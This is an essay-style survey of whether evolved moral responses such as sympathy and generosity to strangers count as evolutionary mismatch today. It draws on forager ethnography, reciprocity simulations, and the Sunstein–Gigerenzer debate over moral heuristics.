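# Whether evolved moral psychology generalizes beyond its ancestral setting

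## What moral psychology evolved to do, and what it means to generalize

Moral psychology is the study of how people judge right and wrong and of the feelings that move them to act on those judgments. The term also refers to those judgments and feelings themselves. On the evolutionary view, natural selection shaped much of this psychology during the several hundred thousand years when all humans lived by hunting and gathering, mostly among people they knew. People now apply the same responses to anonymous markets, weapons that kill on another continent, emissions that spread through the whole atmosphere, and some eight billion strangers.

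Biologists call a trait mismatched when it helped organisms survive and reproduce under earlier conditions but, because conditions changed, no longer helps or now does harm. Many writers think human morality is mismatched in this way. They think, for example, that people feel too little for distant victims or distrust trade because their feelings evolved in smaller societies. Judging such a claim requires knowing what the responses evolved to do and in what surroundings, and specifying what would count as failure.

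### Five moral responses and their proposed functions

Sympathy, the pull to relieve someone else's distress, is easiest to explain among relatives. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping can spread when r × b > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness through recent common ancestors, which is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins. In 1971, Robert Trivers described how helping could also evolve between non-relatives. If two people meet repeatedly, a small favor to someone in great need may bring back a larger one later, and sympathy directs favors toward people in need.

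Trivers argues that guilt repairs partnerships, because someone who cheats a partner and then feels bad enough to make amends keeps a relationship worth more than they gained by cheating.

Anger at cheats discourages exploitation. This works well between two partners but poorly in a large group. In *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, Boyd and Richerson illustrate the problem with a battle in which one of 300 fighters hangs back. His absence hardly changes the odds of victory, yet whoever punishes him bears the whole burden of doing so. Theorists therefore still dispute why people get angry at cheats who haven't harmed them personally. Some point to the good reputation that punishers earn, others to norms that a group teaches and enforces.

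Explanations for the reluctance to injure other people are less settled. A common proposal is that anyone who hurt a campmate lost a partner and risked revenge from the victim's relatives, so a reluctance that took hold before people could weigh the consequences protected them from serious mistakes.

Darwin thought that a tribe with many loyal and courageous members would defeat most other tribes. Some modern theorists apply this idea to culture, arguing that groups whose norms sustain cooperation grow at the expense of groups whose norms do not. Others think loyalty benefited individuals because their allies protected them. This argument depends partly on how much violence there was between ancient groups, which researchers disagree about.

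### Function and motive

The evolutionary function of helping is different from people's motives for helping. A trait's function is the effect that led natural selection to favor it, while a motive is what the person wants. A father who gets up at night for a crying baby wants the baby to be all right, not to spread his genes. Adoptive parents who share no recent ancestry with the child get up too. Selection favored attachment to the infant in one's care, presumably because that infant was usually one's own.

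The reason a feeling evolved can differ from the motive of the person who has it. Even if sympathy evolved because it benefited sympathetic people, it doesn't follow that they are secretly after those benefits, as cynics assume. A friend who visits only for what she can get makes a worse partner than one who is simply fond of you, so selection for beneficial friendships may well produce people who like their friends for their own sakes. It is just as much a mistake to think that a feeling's evolutionary function settles what the feeling ought to be about.

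Cues, such as a cry or a familiar face, also trigger motives. A cue can persist after it has lost its link with survival and reproduction, and it then produces the feeling as strongly as ever. How far cues have lost that link depends on how people used to live.

### The ancestral setting

The ancestral setting of a trait is the range of social and physical conditions in which natural selection shaped it. For moral responses, the main evidence comes from anthropologists' observations, over the last century or so, of foragers, people who live by hunting and gathering. In *Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure*, Hill, Walker and colleagues (2011) pooled records of who lived with whom among 5,067 people in 32 forager societies. The average person lived in a band of 28.2 adults. Parents, children and siblings made up less than a tenth of a typical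 band, and most of its members were genetically unrelated.

A detailed study of one people found a similar pattern. In *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, Dyble, Migliano and colleagues (2021) compiled family trees for 15 camps of the Palanan Agta, foragers of the northern Philippines. Camps held 18.1 adults on average, and an adult's mean relatedness to the other adults in camp was 0.074, a little over half that of first cousins. The mean is 0.080 across 34 forager populations and 0.34 in meerkat groups. Under Hamilton's rule, the Agta figure implies that kinship alone favors helping a randomly chosen campmate only if the recipient gains more than 13 times what the helper loses.

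So kinship probably cannot explain forager cooperation by itself, though that calculation understates its role. Agta households share most small food items within clusters of close relatives, so the recipient is seldom random. In-laws also have a stake in each other's children, and when Dyble and colleagues include that stake, the figure roughly doubles, to 0.154.

Foragers also had ties beyond their own band. The average Agta adult had genetic kin in about four of the 15 camps, and the average household could have lived in nearly seven, because it could draw on both spouses' relatives. For *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates*, Hill, Wood and colleagues (2014) interviewed Ache foragers in South America and Hadza foragers in Tanzania about their interactions with adults of the same sex across many bands. For two adults picked at random, the yearly chance of a cultural or cooperative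 interaction ranged from 5 to 29 percent, and a ritual relationship raised it more than kinship did. Bird, Bird and colleagues (2019) state in the subtitle of *Variability in the organization and size of hunter-gatherer groups* that foragers do not live in small-scale societies.

A more basic dispute concerns the size of the groups themselves. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, reject the "nomadic-egalitarian model", which holds that until about 12,000 years ago people lived in small, mobile bands of rough equals. On their "diverse histories" model, such bands were one arrangement among several throughout the Late Pleistocene, roughly 129,000 to 11,500 years ago. Group size varied widely even in the classic cases. In 1964 an anthropologist recorded nine camps of the !Kung of southern Africa, which held from 9 to 117 people. The Arrernte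 of central Australia, who numbered about 2,000, gathered from across their territory for a festival that lasted more than four months. Where food was dense and predictable, as on rich coasts, some forager villages had more than 1,000 inhabitants. The Calusa of Florida grew almost nothing, yet a hereditary ruler collected tribute from 50 to 60 villages.

It is unclear whether such places were common enough to matter for evolution. Singh and Glowacki imagine 500 equal patches of land, 499 of them as thinly settled as !Kung country and one as crowded as the densest forager settlements of New Guinea. About one person in four would live in the crowded patch. The example shows that rare places can hold many people, but its share of crowded patches is an assumption, and nobody knows the real share. Direct traces of settled or unequal foragers in the Pleistocene come mostly from Europe and the Mediterranean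 rim and are mostly younger than 35,000 years. For Africa, Singh and Glowacki list 27 sites, dating from about 130,000 to 40,000 years ago, where people exploited dense and reliable food. These sites are better evidence that conditions allowed large settlements than that such settlements existed. Singh and Glowacki reply that few archaeologists have worked in Africa and that the sea, now 120 meters higher than at the last glacial maximum, has probably covered many of the best sites. These reasons plausibly explain why direct evidence from Africa is missing, but they don't replace it.

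Boyd and Richerson instead set aside settled, ranked societies and look only at mobile foragers, the people the small-band picture describes. In 1771 a European traveler near the Coppermine River, in Arctic Canada, saw between 350 and 600 people using a driveline, a long row of stone cairns or fencing that funnels caribou toward waiting hunters. In eastern Colorado, about 8,500 years ago, hunters drove some 200 bison into a ravine, and archaeologists estimate from the quantity of meat that 150 people took part. Boyd and Richerson conclude that if people regularly cooperated on this scale, modern cooperation in large groups is an adaptation to large groups rather than a small-band instinct misfiring in a crowded world.

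The cases were chosen from places where large-scale cooperation seemed likely, so they establish that it happened but are weak evidence of how often. One objection is that big hunts were too infrequent to shape anyone's psychology. The reply is that a single autumn hunt could supply the hides and fat that a northern people needed to survive the winter, and that communal hunting goes back a few hundred thousand years. Geography is a harder problem, because communal hunts cluster above 30 degrees of latitude, while modern humans evolved in Africa, and observers have never recorded large communal hunts among the Hadza or the !Kung. Only three early sites in East Africa preserve enough evidence to reconstruct how people hunted, and two of them suggest communal hunting.

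### Why the inference from living foragers is uncertain

Almost everything above is an inference from recent people to people who lived long ago. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* points out that living foragers show social life in detail but little of how it changed, while artifacts record change over time but reveal little about social life.

Recent foragers are also an unusual sample. Farmers and industrial states took over many of the richest river valleys and coasts, so the foragers whom anthropologists met may have lived on what was left. Two studies found no difference in plant productivity between the habitats of foragers and farmers. But they left out industrial societies, and therefore valleys like the Nile and the Mississippi. Plant productivity can also overstate how much food a habitat offers, since much of what grows in a rainforest is wood.

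Contact with neighbors also changed foragers' societies. By one estimate, the Mbuti of the Congo basin got 60 percent of their calories through exchange with farmers. The !Kung, who are often used as a model of Stone Age life, seem to have had hereditary leaders and named, landholding groups before herders moved into their country in the 1920s. The Agta trade more than a quarter of their foraged food by weight, usually for rice, and people in some camps now live largely by farm labor. A band's egalitarianism may therefore be ancient, or it may be left over from a society that lost its hierarchy when a stronger neighbor took its land and began settling its disputes.

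How much this uncertainty matters depends on the claim. The disputed group sizes range from a few dozen people to a few thousand. That difference matters a lot for whether kindness toward a stranger from one's own people is a mistake of instinct, because a village of a thousand, unlike a camp of thirty, contains many near-strangers. It matters much less for responses to a famine overseas or a warming atmosphere, because neither side supposes that anyone in the Pleistocene dealt with millions of people or could injure someone on another continent.

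### Distribution shift

In computer science, a distribution shift is a difference between the situations on which a system was trained or selected and the situations it now meets. Suppose a program learns to recognize cows from photographs taken in pastures and is then shown a cow on a beach. It will do well if it learned the shape of the animal but fail if it learned to look for grass, and nobody could have told from its performance on pastures which it had learned.

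Natural selection cannot favor one rule over another when both give the same results, so it can leave unclear which rule people evolved to follow. In a forager camp, "help whoever is suffering in front of you" and "help those who can later help you or your kin" would have picked out mostly the same people. Today, someone may see a stranger suffering on a screen who is unlikely ever to help them or their kin, and only the first rule would lead them to help.

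An evolved response generalizes if it keeps working in conditions unlike those in which it formed. Fear of heights, for example, keeps people back from the edge of a skyscraper, though skyscrapers did not exist when that fear evolved. The wider the range of ancestral conditions, the smaller the shift to a modern city, so the debate over Pleistocene villages matters to whether moral psychology generalizes today.

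### Three standards for "working"

A response works by the fitness standard if it still serves survival and reproduction. It works by the reflective standard if the person would endorse it after informed reflection. It works by the moral standard if it conforms to a stated ethical principle, such as that equal lives deserve equal weight.

When a woman sends $100 anonymously to poor strangers in a distant country, her sympathy has failed by the fitness standard. She loses $100, the recipients are not her kin and will never repay her, and the gift does nothing for her reputation because nobody knows about it.

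If she were told all this, including the theory of how sympathy evolved, and asked whether she would do it again, she might well say that she never expected thanks and wanted the strangers to be better off. The gift would then pass the reflective standard. It would fail if she learned that the charity had wasted the money and wished she had kept it. The gift passes under the principle of equal weight if $100 does more good for the recipients than it would have done for her, which is likely when they are much poorer. A principle that put her own children's needs first might condemn the same gift.

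In the opposite case, a manager who gives a job to his nephew over a better candidate may serve his genes while violating any principle of equal treatment. Many managers would stand by this choice on reflection, though others would not. Whether a person endorses a choice is therefore a separate test from whether it is morally correct, even though a thoughtful person will hope that the two agree.

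If a writer doesn't state the standard for judging whether a moral instinct generalizes, their politics can shape the answer without readers noticing. In 1979 the economist Friedrich Hayek described the demand for a just distribution of income as an atavism, an instinct left over from life in hunting bands, and as a threat to the market order. A socialist could accept Hayek's entire account of prehistory and still conclude that the instinct is sound and the market is at fault. The historical claim that conditions have changed doesn't settle whether the feeling or the institution should change, which is a question of value.

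Any moral standard also needs a view of whose interests count. The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society treats as mattering for their own sake. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the image in the 1980s. A being can be inside the circle and still receive less weight than those nearer the center. A person's circle can also be much smaller than the group of people they cooperate with. Boyd and Richerson describe the peoples of northern California, who distrusted foreigners but let them come to trade. Anyone who robbed or killed a trader created a grievance that would require compensation, perhaps after a damaging war, so traders were reasonably safe whether or not their hosts cared about them.

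## How to test a claim of evolutionary mismatch, with generosity to strangers as the case

The woman who sends $100 anonymously to strangers abroad is worse off by the fitness standard, but that alone doesn't make her sympathy a case of mismatch. Living things come to harm for many reasons, including infection and old age, and some traits have always done some harm. Anyone who claims a mismatch has to show that a change in conditions explains the harm.

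### What a mismatch claim must show

Biologists can show an evolutionary mismatch in some insects. Many species that breed in water find it by the polarized light that ponds reflect. Solar panels reflect such light even more strongly, so the insects prefer the panels and lay their eggs there, where no larva can live. Gábor Horváth and his colleagues measured the light from panels and from water and gave several species a choice of surfaces. When they put white borders, which do not polarize light, around the panels, the panels became 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects.

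Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, use this case to list what a researcher should establish. She must name the trait and the population that has it, show that offspring inherit it, and describe the ancestral setting and what the trait did there. She must also identify the new condition, the harm, and a mechanism that connects the two. Few studies establish all of this, and Lloyd and colleagues treat confirmation as a matter of degree. They don't require the trait to have once been useful. Birds on remote islands, for example, often lose their fear of mammals, perhaps because fear took time from other activities, or perhaps only because selection no longer removed mutations that weakened it. Either way, they suffer when predators arrive. Most mismatch claims about morality do say that the response was once useful, so researchers who make them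 must also show what the use was.

The evolved trait is easy to misidentify. Hardening of the arteries kills many people in rich countries but may hardly have existed before farming, so it can't be the trait that evolved. Instead, some set of appetites and bodily processes evolved, and these produce the disease when combined with a modern diet. Similarly, if a moral failing such as indifference to a distant famine has an evolutionary explanation, the evolved trait is probably a response to certain cues, and the indifference results when those cues are missing.

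To learn what a trait used to do, biologists compare related species or populations. Family trees of human populations show, for instance, that the ability to digest milk in adulthood evolved recently. For behavior, biologists often have to rely on evidence from living foragers, which makes their conclusions uncertain.

Comparisons across cultures can also link the harm to the new condition. People on the Trobriand Islands of Melanesia eat much as people did before farming, and even those with the most fatty deposits in their blood vessels have about as few as the healthiest people on a Western diet. This comparison is a reason to run dietary trials, which are still needed because islanders differ from city dwellers in much besides food.

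Evidence about development can separate mismatch from ordinary damage. The Dutch went through a seven-month famine late in the Second World War. People who were in the womb at the time later had more diet-related disease than people born before or after. Hunger may simply have injured them, or their bodies may have adjusted before birth to a lifetime of scarcity, only for them to have plenty to eat later. That adjustment would have made sense when a mother's hunger was a good predictor of scarcity in her child's life. Only the second explanation is a mismatch, and later research has supported it.

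### The gift that nobody can return

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives players money to divide however they like with an anonymous stranger. Players could keep it all without anyone knowing who they were, yet they often give a substantial share. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, compare these players to travelers who tip a waiter in a country they will never visit again.

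On one account, giving to strangers is a mismatch. Our ancestors dealt mostly with people they would see again, and helping was beneficial because favors were returned. There was therefore little selection for a separate response to one-shot encounters, in which people will not meet again. People still help when they have such an encounter in an experiment or a restaurant abroad. Richerson and Boyd, who reject this account, call it the big mistake hypothesis.

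A mismatch claim is hard to test, first because it is hard to tell which trait evolved. Several rules would have suited camp life equally well. A player who shares $10 with a stranger might be following "help people who may be able to help you later", "help anyone who isn't an enemy", or "do whatever people around here expect". The gift is a misfire of reciprocity only if the player is following the first rule.

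It is also unclear why the misfire would persist. Foragers had ties across many bands and must sometimes have met people they were unlikely to see again. Anyone who could recognize those encounters and avoid sharing meat in them would seem to have had an advantage.

### When one mistake costs more than another

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argue that nobody can be certain of never meeting a stranger again, because two people may meet again as long as both are alive. Anyone deciding whether to help a stranger therefore has to guess. Helping someone who never reappears wastes one favor, while turning away someone who does reappear may forfeit years of exchange.

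Let p be the chance of meeting again, G the net gain from the lasting partnership that a first kindness would open, and c the cost of helping. Helping brings an expected gain of pG and an expected loss of (1 − p)c, so it pays when

pG > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c/(G + c).

With the invented numbers G = 9 and c = 1, helping is worthwhile on average whenever p is above 0.1. A woman who is 85 percent sure she will never see a stranger again should still help him, because her expected gain is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 and her expected loss is 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. If she meets many such strangers, most of her help will go unreturned, but she will still end up better off than someone who helps only when a return is likely.

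To test whether natural selection would produce this policy, Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 agents, simple programs with heritable settings, over 10,000 generations. In each generation, they paired the agents at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. In every round, each player can give up an amount c to give the other a larger benefit b. A player always does better within a round by refusing, but two players who both help do better than two who both refuse. Some pairs played a single round. The others had a fixed probability of continuing after each round, and their games averaged between 2 and 100 rounds, depending on the run.

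An agent did not know whether its game was repeated. Its only cue was a number that tended to be higher in repeated games, with some overlap. It then played either tit-for-tat, which helps in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's last move, or a strategy that refuses to help in every round. Agents with higher payoffs left more offspring.

In one set of runs, every agent correctly calculated from its cue the odds that a game was one-shot. The agents could evolve only in how often they helped after concluding that a game was probably one-shot, and this frequency started near zero. When half of all games were one-shot, help gave the recipient three times what it took from the helper, and cues were of middling quality, 16 percent of these conclusions were wrong. The agents still evolved to help in 87 percent of the games they judged probably one-shot if repeated games averaged 5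 rounds, and in 96 percent if they averaged 10. Better cues cut the error to 7 percent, and the agents still helped 47 percent of the time when repeated games averaged 10 rounds.

These figures make sense under the formula above. If c is 1, b is 3 and the partner plays tit-for-tat, helping throughout a 10-round game earns 2 per round, or 20 in all, while refusing earns 3 in the first round and nothing after that. G is therefore 17, and helping is the better choice if the chance of a repeated game is above 1 in 18, or 5.6 percent. A chance of 16 percent is well above that threshold, and 7 percent is just above it. With 5 rounds, G falls to 7 and the threshold rises to 12.5 percent.

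In the other set of runs, agents always acted on their conclusion, but the amount of evidence they needed to reach it could evolve. They came to require very strong evidence before concluding that a game was one-shot. With the same payoffs, they helped in about 60 percent of the games that really were one-shot and refused in 1 percent of the repeated ones.

Delton and colleagues found results like these under most of the conditions they tried, including some with accidental refusals. The exceptions were mainly conditions where cooperation would not have brought a net benefit even in repeated games. They varied the share of one-shot games from 10 to 90 percent, and they think even 10 percent is about ten times too high for band-living foragers. So the evidence that foragers often met people from other bands, though a problem for the simple form of the big mistake hypothesis, does little to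 weaken this model.

The model's simulated environment never changes, so the model alone doesn't support the mismatch claim that people usually cite it for. One-shot games are present from the first generation, and generosity evolves in them because it benefits agents on average. An agent that helps a partner it never meets again takes a loss, but helping was still the better choice given what it knew. A mismatch claim also has to show that people now have so many one-shot encounters, or can identify them with such confidence, that the old policy loses more than it gains. Testing this would take data on how people's dealings with strangers actually turn out, which the simulations can't provide.

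### Whether people can tell the difference

In 2003 the economist Ernst Fehr and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich objected that players know whether a game is one-time or repeated. Players cooperate more when they expect to face the same partner again, so they are not mistaking strangers for people they will keep meeting.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks people respond to one-shot encounters just as they do to repeated ones, but not much of one for Delton and colleagues. Their model predicts a difference, since its agents helped 99 percent of the time in repeated games and 60 percent in one-shot games. The model still has to explain why generosity in one-shot games stays so far above zero, and it does, because an agent loses more by mistaking a repeated game for a one-shot game than by making the opposite mistake.

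But an experimenter's promise ought to bring p close to zero, and most players say they believed it. Delton and colleagues reply that the process that produces such statements may not be the one that governs giving. As evidence, they note that verbal assurances of anonymity often fail to make players more selfish, while a procedure that visibly guarantees anonymity does reduce giving. That fits their account, but it also fits the simpler idea that players don't want the experimenter to think them mean. Their reply also leaves fewer ways to test the hypothesis. If what people say they believe counts for little, a researcher can test it only by changing the cues and watching what people do.

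In a 2015 review of the field, the biologists Nichola Raihani and Redouan Bshary warned against reading too much into laboratory games. Outside the laboratory, a person can be wrong about whether anyone is watching or whether she will meet the other person again, and either mistake can leave her much worse off.

### Apology, forgiveness and learned norms

In the simulations, an agent that refuses in the first round refuses forever, so one wrong guess ends the partnership. People, however, can apologize. In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, Zefferman (2013) rebuilt the model and replaced the permanent refuser with a repentant player, which refuses once and helps from then on.

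This player saves c by refusing to help at the first meeting. If there is a second meeting, its tit-for-tat partner retaliates by withholding b, and after that the two cooperate. Let P be the share of games that are one-shot and w the chance of each further round in the rest. If agents have no cue to which kind of game they are in, helping first can persist against this player only when (1 − P)wb > c. With P at 0.5 and w at 0.9, the benefit must be more than 2.2 times the cost. Against a player who never repents, 1.2 times is enough. In the invented example, apology shrinks G, the advantage of helping at once over refusing and making up later. If G is only 1, p has to be above 0.5 for helping at once to be the better choice.

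Zefferman then gave 5 percent of the starting population a forgiving strategy, which overlooks a single refusal and retaliates only after two in a row. He also made the repentant player warier, so that it refuses once, helps once, and continues only if its partner helps too. Tit-for-tat players retaliate against this warier player and lose the partnership, while forgiving players keep theirs and spread. But once most players forgive a first refusal, a player loses nothing by refusing first. Helping strangers all but disappeared, and agents came to refuse in the first round even when the cue strongly suggested a repeated game. A separate calculation, with no cues, tested whether helping first was stable under 250 combinations of conditions. It was stable against permanent refusers in more than four-fifths of them, against simple repentant players in 64 percent, and in none once the population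 contained both forgivers and the warier repentant players.

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) replied to an earlier criticism along these lines, maintaining that uncertainty should generally favor generosity wherever cooperation yields gains. Delton and Krasnow called Zefferman's study an independent replication in the title of a 2014 response. Zefferman did get their result when he included only their two strategies.

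His other results show that it depends on those strategies. They don't show that stinginess was the likely outcome among real people, who both forgive and bear grudges. Stinginess also depends on a particular mix of strategies, and Zefferman notes that the right new strategies can upset any equilibrium in a repeated game. The argument depends heavily on how much a forager lost by being cold at a first meeting, which is a question for fieldwork.

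Zefferman himself thinks that people evolved to learn the rules of the group they grow up in, which he calls a norm psychology. If groups settle into different habits, a newcomer does best by adopting the local ones. Groups with more cooperative norms then tend to outcompete others, much as Darwin supposed of tribes. On this view, a player who shares her money with a stranger is following a rule she learned from her own group.

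In experiments in 15 small-scale societies, players' generosity varied widely. How much a society traded in markets and how much its daily life rewarded cooperation predicted players' behavior much better than their individual characteristics did. A fixed instinct to share would not produce that pattern, but a response that people adjust to local experience might, since someone who grows up around a market learns that strangers often become customers. Krasnow and Delton doubt that theories based on competition between groups have ever made a distinctive prediction that the data confirmed. Comparing children across societies might help test whether generosity follows learned norms. If it does, young children from different societies should behave alike and differ more as they get older.

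Even if Zefferman is right, there could still be a mismatch, because people can inherit habits as well as genes. Lloyd and colleagues give the example of Italy, which handed power to its regions in the 1970s. Northern regions had a tradition of cooperation among equals that went back to medieval trade guilds, and they governed themselves better than southern regions, where people had long competed for the favor of superiors. People in both the north and the south brought old habits to a new task, like players who follow the rules of ordinary politeness in an economics experiment.

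### Where the harm comes from

Lloyd and colleagues count a trait as mismatched only if it harms fitness or welfare in the new setting. Giving away a few dollars in an experiment barely reduces fitness, and the experiments don't measure whether generous players raise fewer children. At most, then, such gifts are like the anonymous $100, mismatched in the weak sense that they no longer serve fitness, and calling them a mistake requires a standard other than fitness.

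Some moral philosophers make a similar objection to mismatch claims in general. They argue that human psychology is so varied that a writer can always find an evolved tendency to blame for whatever he already dislikes, and can then present the institutions he favors as the ones in danger. Hayek's complaint about the demand for a just distribution of income fits this description well. These critics think it also fits the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who hold that human moral psychology is unfit for problems such as climate change. Anyone can see that climate change is a problem, the critics argue, without a theory of the Pleistocene. They also reject the assumption that minds change slowly and institutions change quickly, because dispositions develop under the norms people grow up with, and a learned norm can last for centuries.

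The critics are right that evolutionary history can't settle whether a behavior is good, but claims about what causes it don't depend on that judgment. Solar panels attract insects because they reflect polarized light, whatever one thinks of solar power. Someone who admires generosity to strangers and someone who thinks it naive can likewise agree on what evidence would show that it grew out of reciprocity, and the evidence may disappoint them both. The critics accept something close to this. They allow that a researcher's values can lead to good research, and they rely on evolutionary evidence themselves when they dispute how violent the human past was.

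Values do influence what people look for. A writer who searches our evolutionary past only for the causes of cruelty and neglect will find some, and may never ask whether it also made people kind to strangers.

A correct history can also help someone who finds that she falls short of her stated standard, because it suggests which cue to change. Horváth's team might have found the white borders by trial and error, but they had a good idea of where to start because they knew what the insects were looking for.

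## When an intuitive moral judgment counts as an error

An insect that lays its eggs on a solar panel has made a mistake, because the larvae die. Moral judgments are harder to check, since people who agree on how a feeling evolved may still disagree about whether it is a mistake.

### Rules of thumb applied where their reasons lapse

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often answer factual questions with heuristics, simple rules of judgment that use few cues and usually work well enough. People guess, for example, that a novel has more words ending in "ing" than words with "n" as the second-to-last letter. This is impossible, because every word ending in "ing" has "n" as its second-to-last letter, but "ing" words come to mind more easily.

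The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) argued that people use heuristics in morality too, and that these produce errors. A rule such as "punish betrayal" makes sense in most cases people meet, but they come to treat it as a principle in its own right and apply it even where the reason for it no longer holds.

One of Sunstein's examples comes from an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, in which participants chose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first had a 2 percent chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of the second had a 1 percent chance, plus a 1 in 10,000 chance that the airbag itself would kill them. More than two-thirds chose the first car. When no airbag was involved, people preferred a risk of 1.01 percent to one of 2 percent, so they hadn't misread the numbers. Sunstein thinks they were punishing a betrayal. A babysitter who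 steals does more damage than a burglar because the family also loses someone it trusted, but an airbag can't betray anyone.

Koehler and Gershoff defend the choice by arguing that the public loses trust in manufacturers and regulators when a safety device kills people. Sunstein replies that this is circular, because trust suffers only if people already mind such deaths more than other deaths. A buyer would also have to be unusually selfless to double her own risk of dying to protect public trust.

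Sunstein's other example is emissions trading. A government issues permits to pollute, and companies that can cut pollution cheaply sell their spare permits to companies that can't, so the total reduction costs less. The philosopher Michael Sandel objected that a fine expresses the community's view that a polluter has done wrong, while a fee makes pollution one more cost of doing business. Sunstein thinks Sandel overextends the sound rule that nobody may pay for permission to do wrong. Governments don't license assault, because the right amount of assault is zero, but the right amount of pollution isn't zero while people want cars and electricity.

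The philosopher Paul Weirich suggested that opponents of trading may not be using this rule. They may see pollution as a failure to cooperate and want it banned for the same reason they want a no-parking zone outside a hospital rather than an expensive parking space. Sunstein pointed out that Weirich had no evidence about how people actually reason, but Sunstein offered no experiment on emissions trading either.

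### The objection that error presupposes a theory

The car buyers presumably wanted to stay alive, so their choice failed by a standard they accepted. Opponents of emissions trading may not accept any standard by which their view is wrong. In *Is Deontology a Heuristic?*, Sunstein says consequentialists think an action's rightness depends on its consequences, while deontologists think some actions are wrong even if their consequences are good. A deontologist can grant that trading cuts pollution cheaply and still think it wrong to sell permits to pollute.

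To avoid taking sides, Sunstein relied on "weak consequentialism", the view that a law's social consequences matter, other things being equal. The legal scholar Matthew Adler pointed out that this view could mean two things. If it means only that consequences count for something, opponents of trading need not be in error, because they can think that other considerations count for more. If it means that consequences often outweigh those considerations, the opponents may well be wrong, but many moral theorists reject this stronger view.

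Sunstein conceded that many of his examples fail on the weaker reading. He suspected that most people, unless they were very stubborn, would come to agree that their intuitions were mistaken by their own standards. He cited experiments in which people became less absolute about values they had called non-negotiable once researchers drew their attention to tradeoffs. These experiments give his hunch some support, but it has to be tested separately for each intuition.

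Barbara Fried, another legal scholar, asked how anyone can tell a heuristic from a principle. Someone guessing at word counts wants the right number, but someone who says a company should never knowingly sell a product that will kill ten people may be using a shortcut for saving lives, or may care about the rule for its own sake. Sunstein's test is whether a judgment fits with everything else the person believes. Fried thought this test favors theories that measure everything in well-being, because their principles fit together easily. She would call something a principle if the person still holds it as an end in itself after hard scrutiny. Sunstein replied that deontologists work hard at coherence too.

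The psychologist Jonathan Baron thought Sunstein should stop looking for a standard of moral error that is neutral between moral theories. Baron counts a judgment as an error if it departs from a correct theory. He thinks disagreement is no reason to reject utilitarianism, which says to maximize total well-being.

### Gigerenzer's reply from ecological rationality

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejects the assumption, held by many people on both sides of this argument, that a heuristic is a second-best substitute for working out which action would have the best results. In *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong* (2005), Sunstein defended the idea of moral error against an earlier essay by Gigerenzer. In *Moral Satisficing* (2010), Gigerenzer argues that people can find the best action only when they know every option, consequence and probability, which is possible in a dice game but rarely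 in life. He proposes ecological rationality instead, the view that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the environment in which people use it. In *Environments That Make Us Smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer explain that heuristics can be accurate because they exploit how information is structured in a particular environment.

Gigerenzer reports that 99.9 percent of people in France and Austria were potential organ donors, compared with 12 percent in Germany. He doubts that differences in character explain this. French law made everyone a potential donor unless they opted out, while German law required people to opt in. Most people in both countries followed the same heuristic of leaving the default alone. Actual donations differ much less. By one estimate he cites, they are 25 to 30 percent higher in opt-out countries.

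A heuristic can also fail to serve its purpose when circumstances change. Some parents try to treat their children equally by splitting each day's attention evenly among them. Suppose three children are born three years apart and each leaves home at 18. The eldest and the youngest each have three years alone with their parents, and the middle child has none. Over their childhoods, the eldest and youngest each get the equivalent of 8.5 years of undivided attention, and the middle child gets 7. With only two children, the rule gives both the same total.

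Gigerenzer says that his account isn't a normative theory, meaning that it doesn't prescribe moral goals. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2012), in *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?*, call ecological rationality normative because it specifies the environments in which people should rely on a heuristic to make better inferences. These statements are compatible because an inference is right or wrong about some fact, while a moral judgment can be called a success only after someone specifies what it is supposed to achieve. For example, Gigerenzer acknowledges that the heuristic "Do what your peers do" can hold a group together and also lead it to discriminate against a minority.

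### Why a simple rule can beat a flexible one

Gigerenzer's claim that ignoring information can improve a judgment rests on a result from statistics. Suppose a method estimates some quantity from a limited sample of experience. Its bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average estimate over all the samples it might have drawn. Its variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around that average. Leaving aside noise that no method could predict,

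expected squared error = bias² + variance.

Each error is the sum of two parts, the difference between the estimate and the method's average and the difference between that average and the truth. When the error is squared and averaged, the cross term disappears because the first part averages to zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a charity worker has to judge how much help each family needs. A simple rule based on the number of children has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, so its expected squared error is 2² + 1 = 5. A flexible method that considers everything about a family has a bias of 0 and a variance of 9, so its expected squared error is 9. The flexible method is right on average but less accurate than the simple rule, because its estimates depend heavily on which few families the worker has known. If she had twice as much experience and both variances fell by half, the methods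 would tie at 4.5. With still more experience, the flexible method would be more accurate.

The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of calculating the best mix of investments from past returns. For his own retirement, he split his money equally among the investments available. Researchers later found that equal division did better than his method, even when the method had ten years of data. With 50 investments, his method would need about 500 years of data to do better than equal division.

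Suppose the charity worker moves to a city where the number of children predicts need less well, and the rule's bias rises to 4. Its expected error becomes 16 + 1 = 17, so the flexible method is now more accurate, with an expected error of 9. This holds only if she has based the flexible method on families in the new city. If all her experience comes from the old one, the flexible method will probably be biased too. Changed conditions are therefore a good reason to distrust a familiar rule, but people who calculate from old experience may do no better.

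The formula also assumes that there is a true value. The number of lives a policy will save has one, but moral theorists dispute whether the wrongness of selling a pollution permit does.

The two sides disagree less about the usefulness of rules than they seem to. Sunstein grants that people who judged every case on its merits might make more moral mistakes, especially when their own interests were at stake. He claims only that the rules sometimes fail and that people should be willing to notice when they do.

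### Automatic responses to unfamiliar problems

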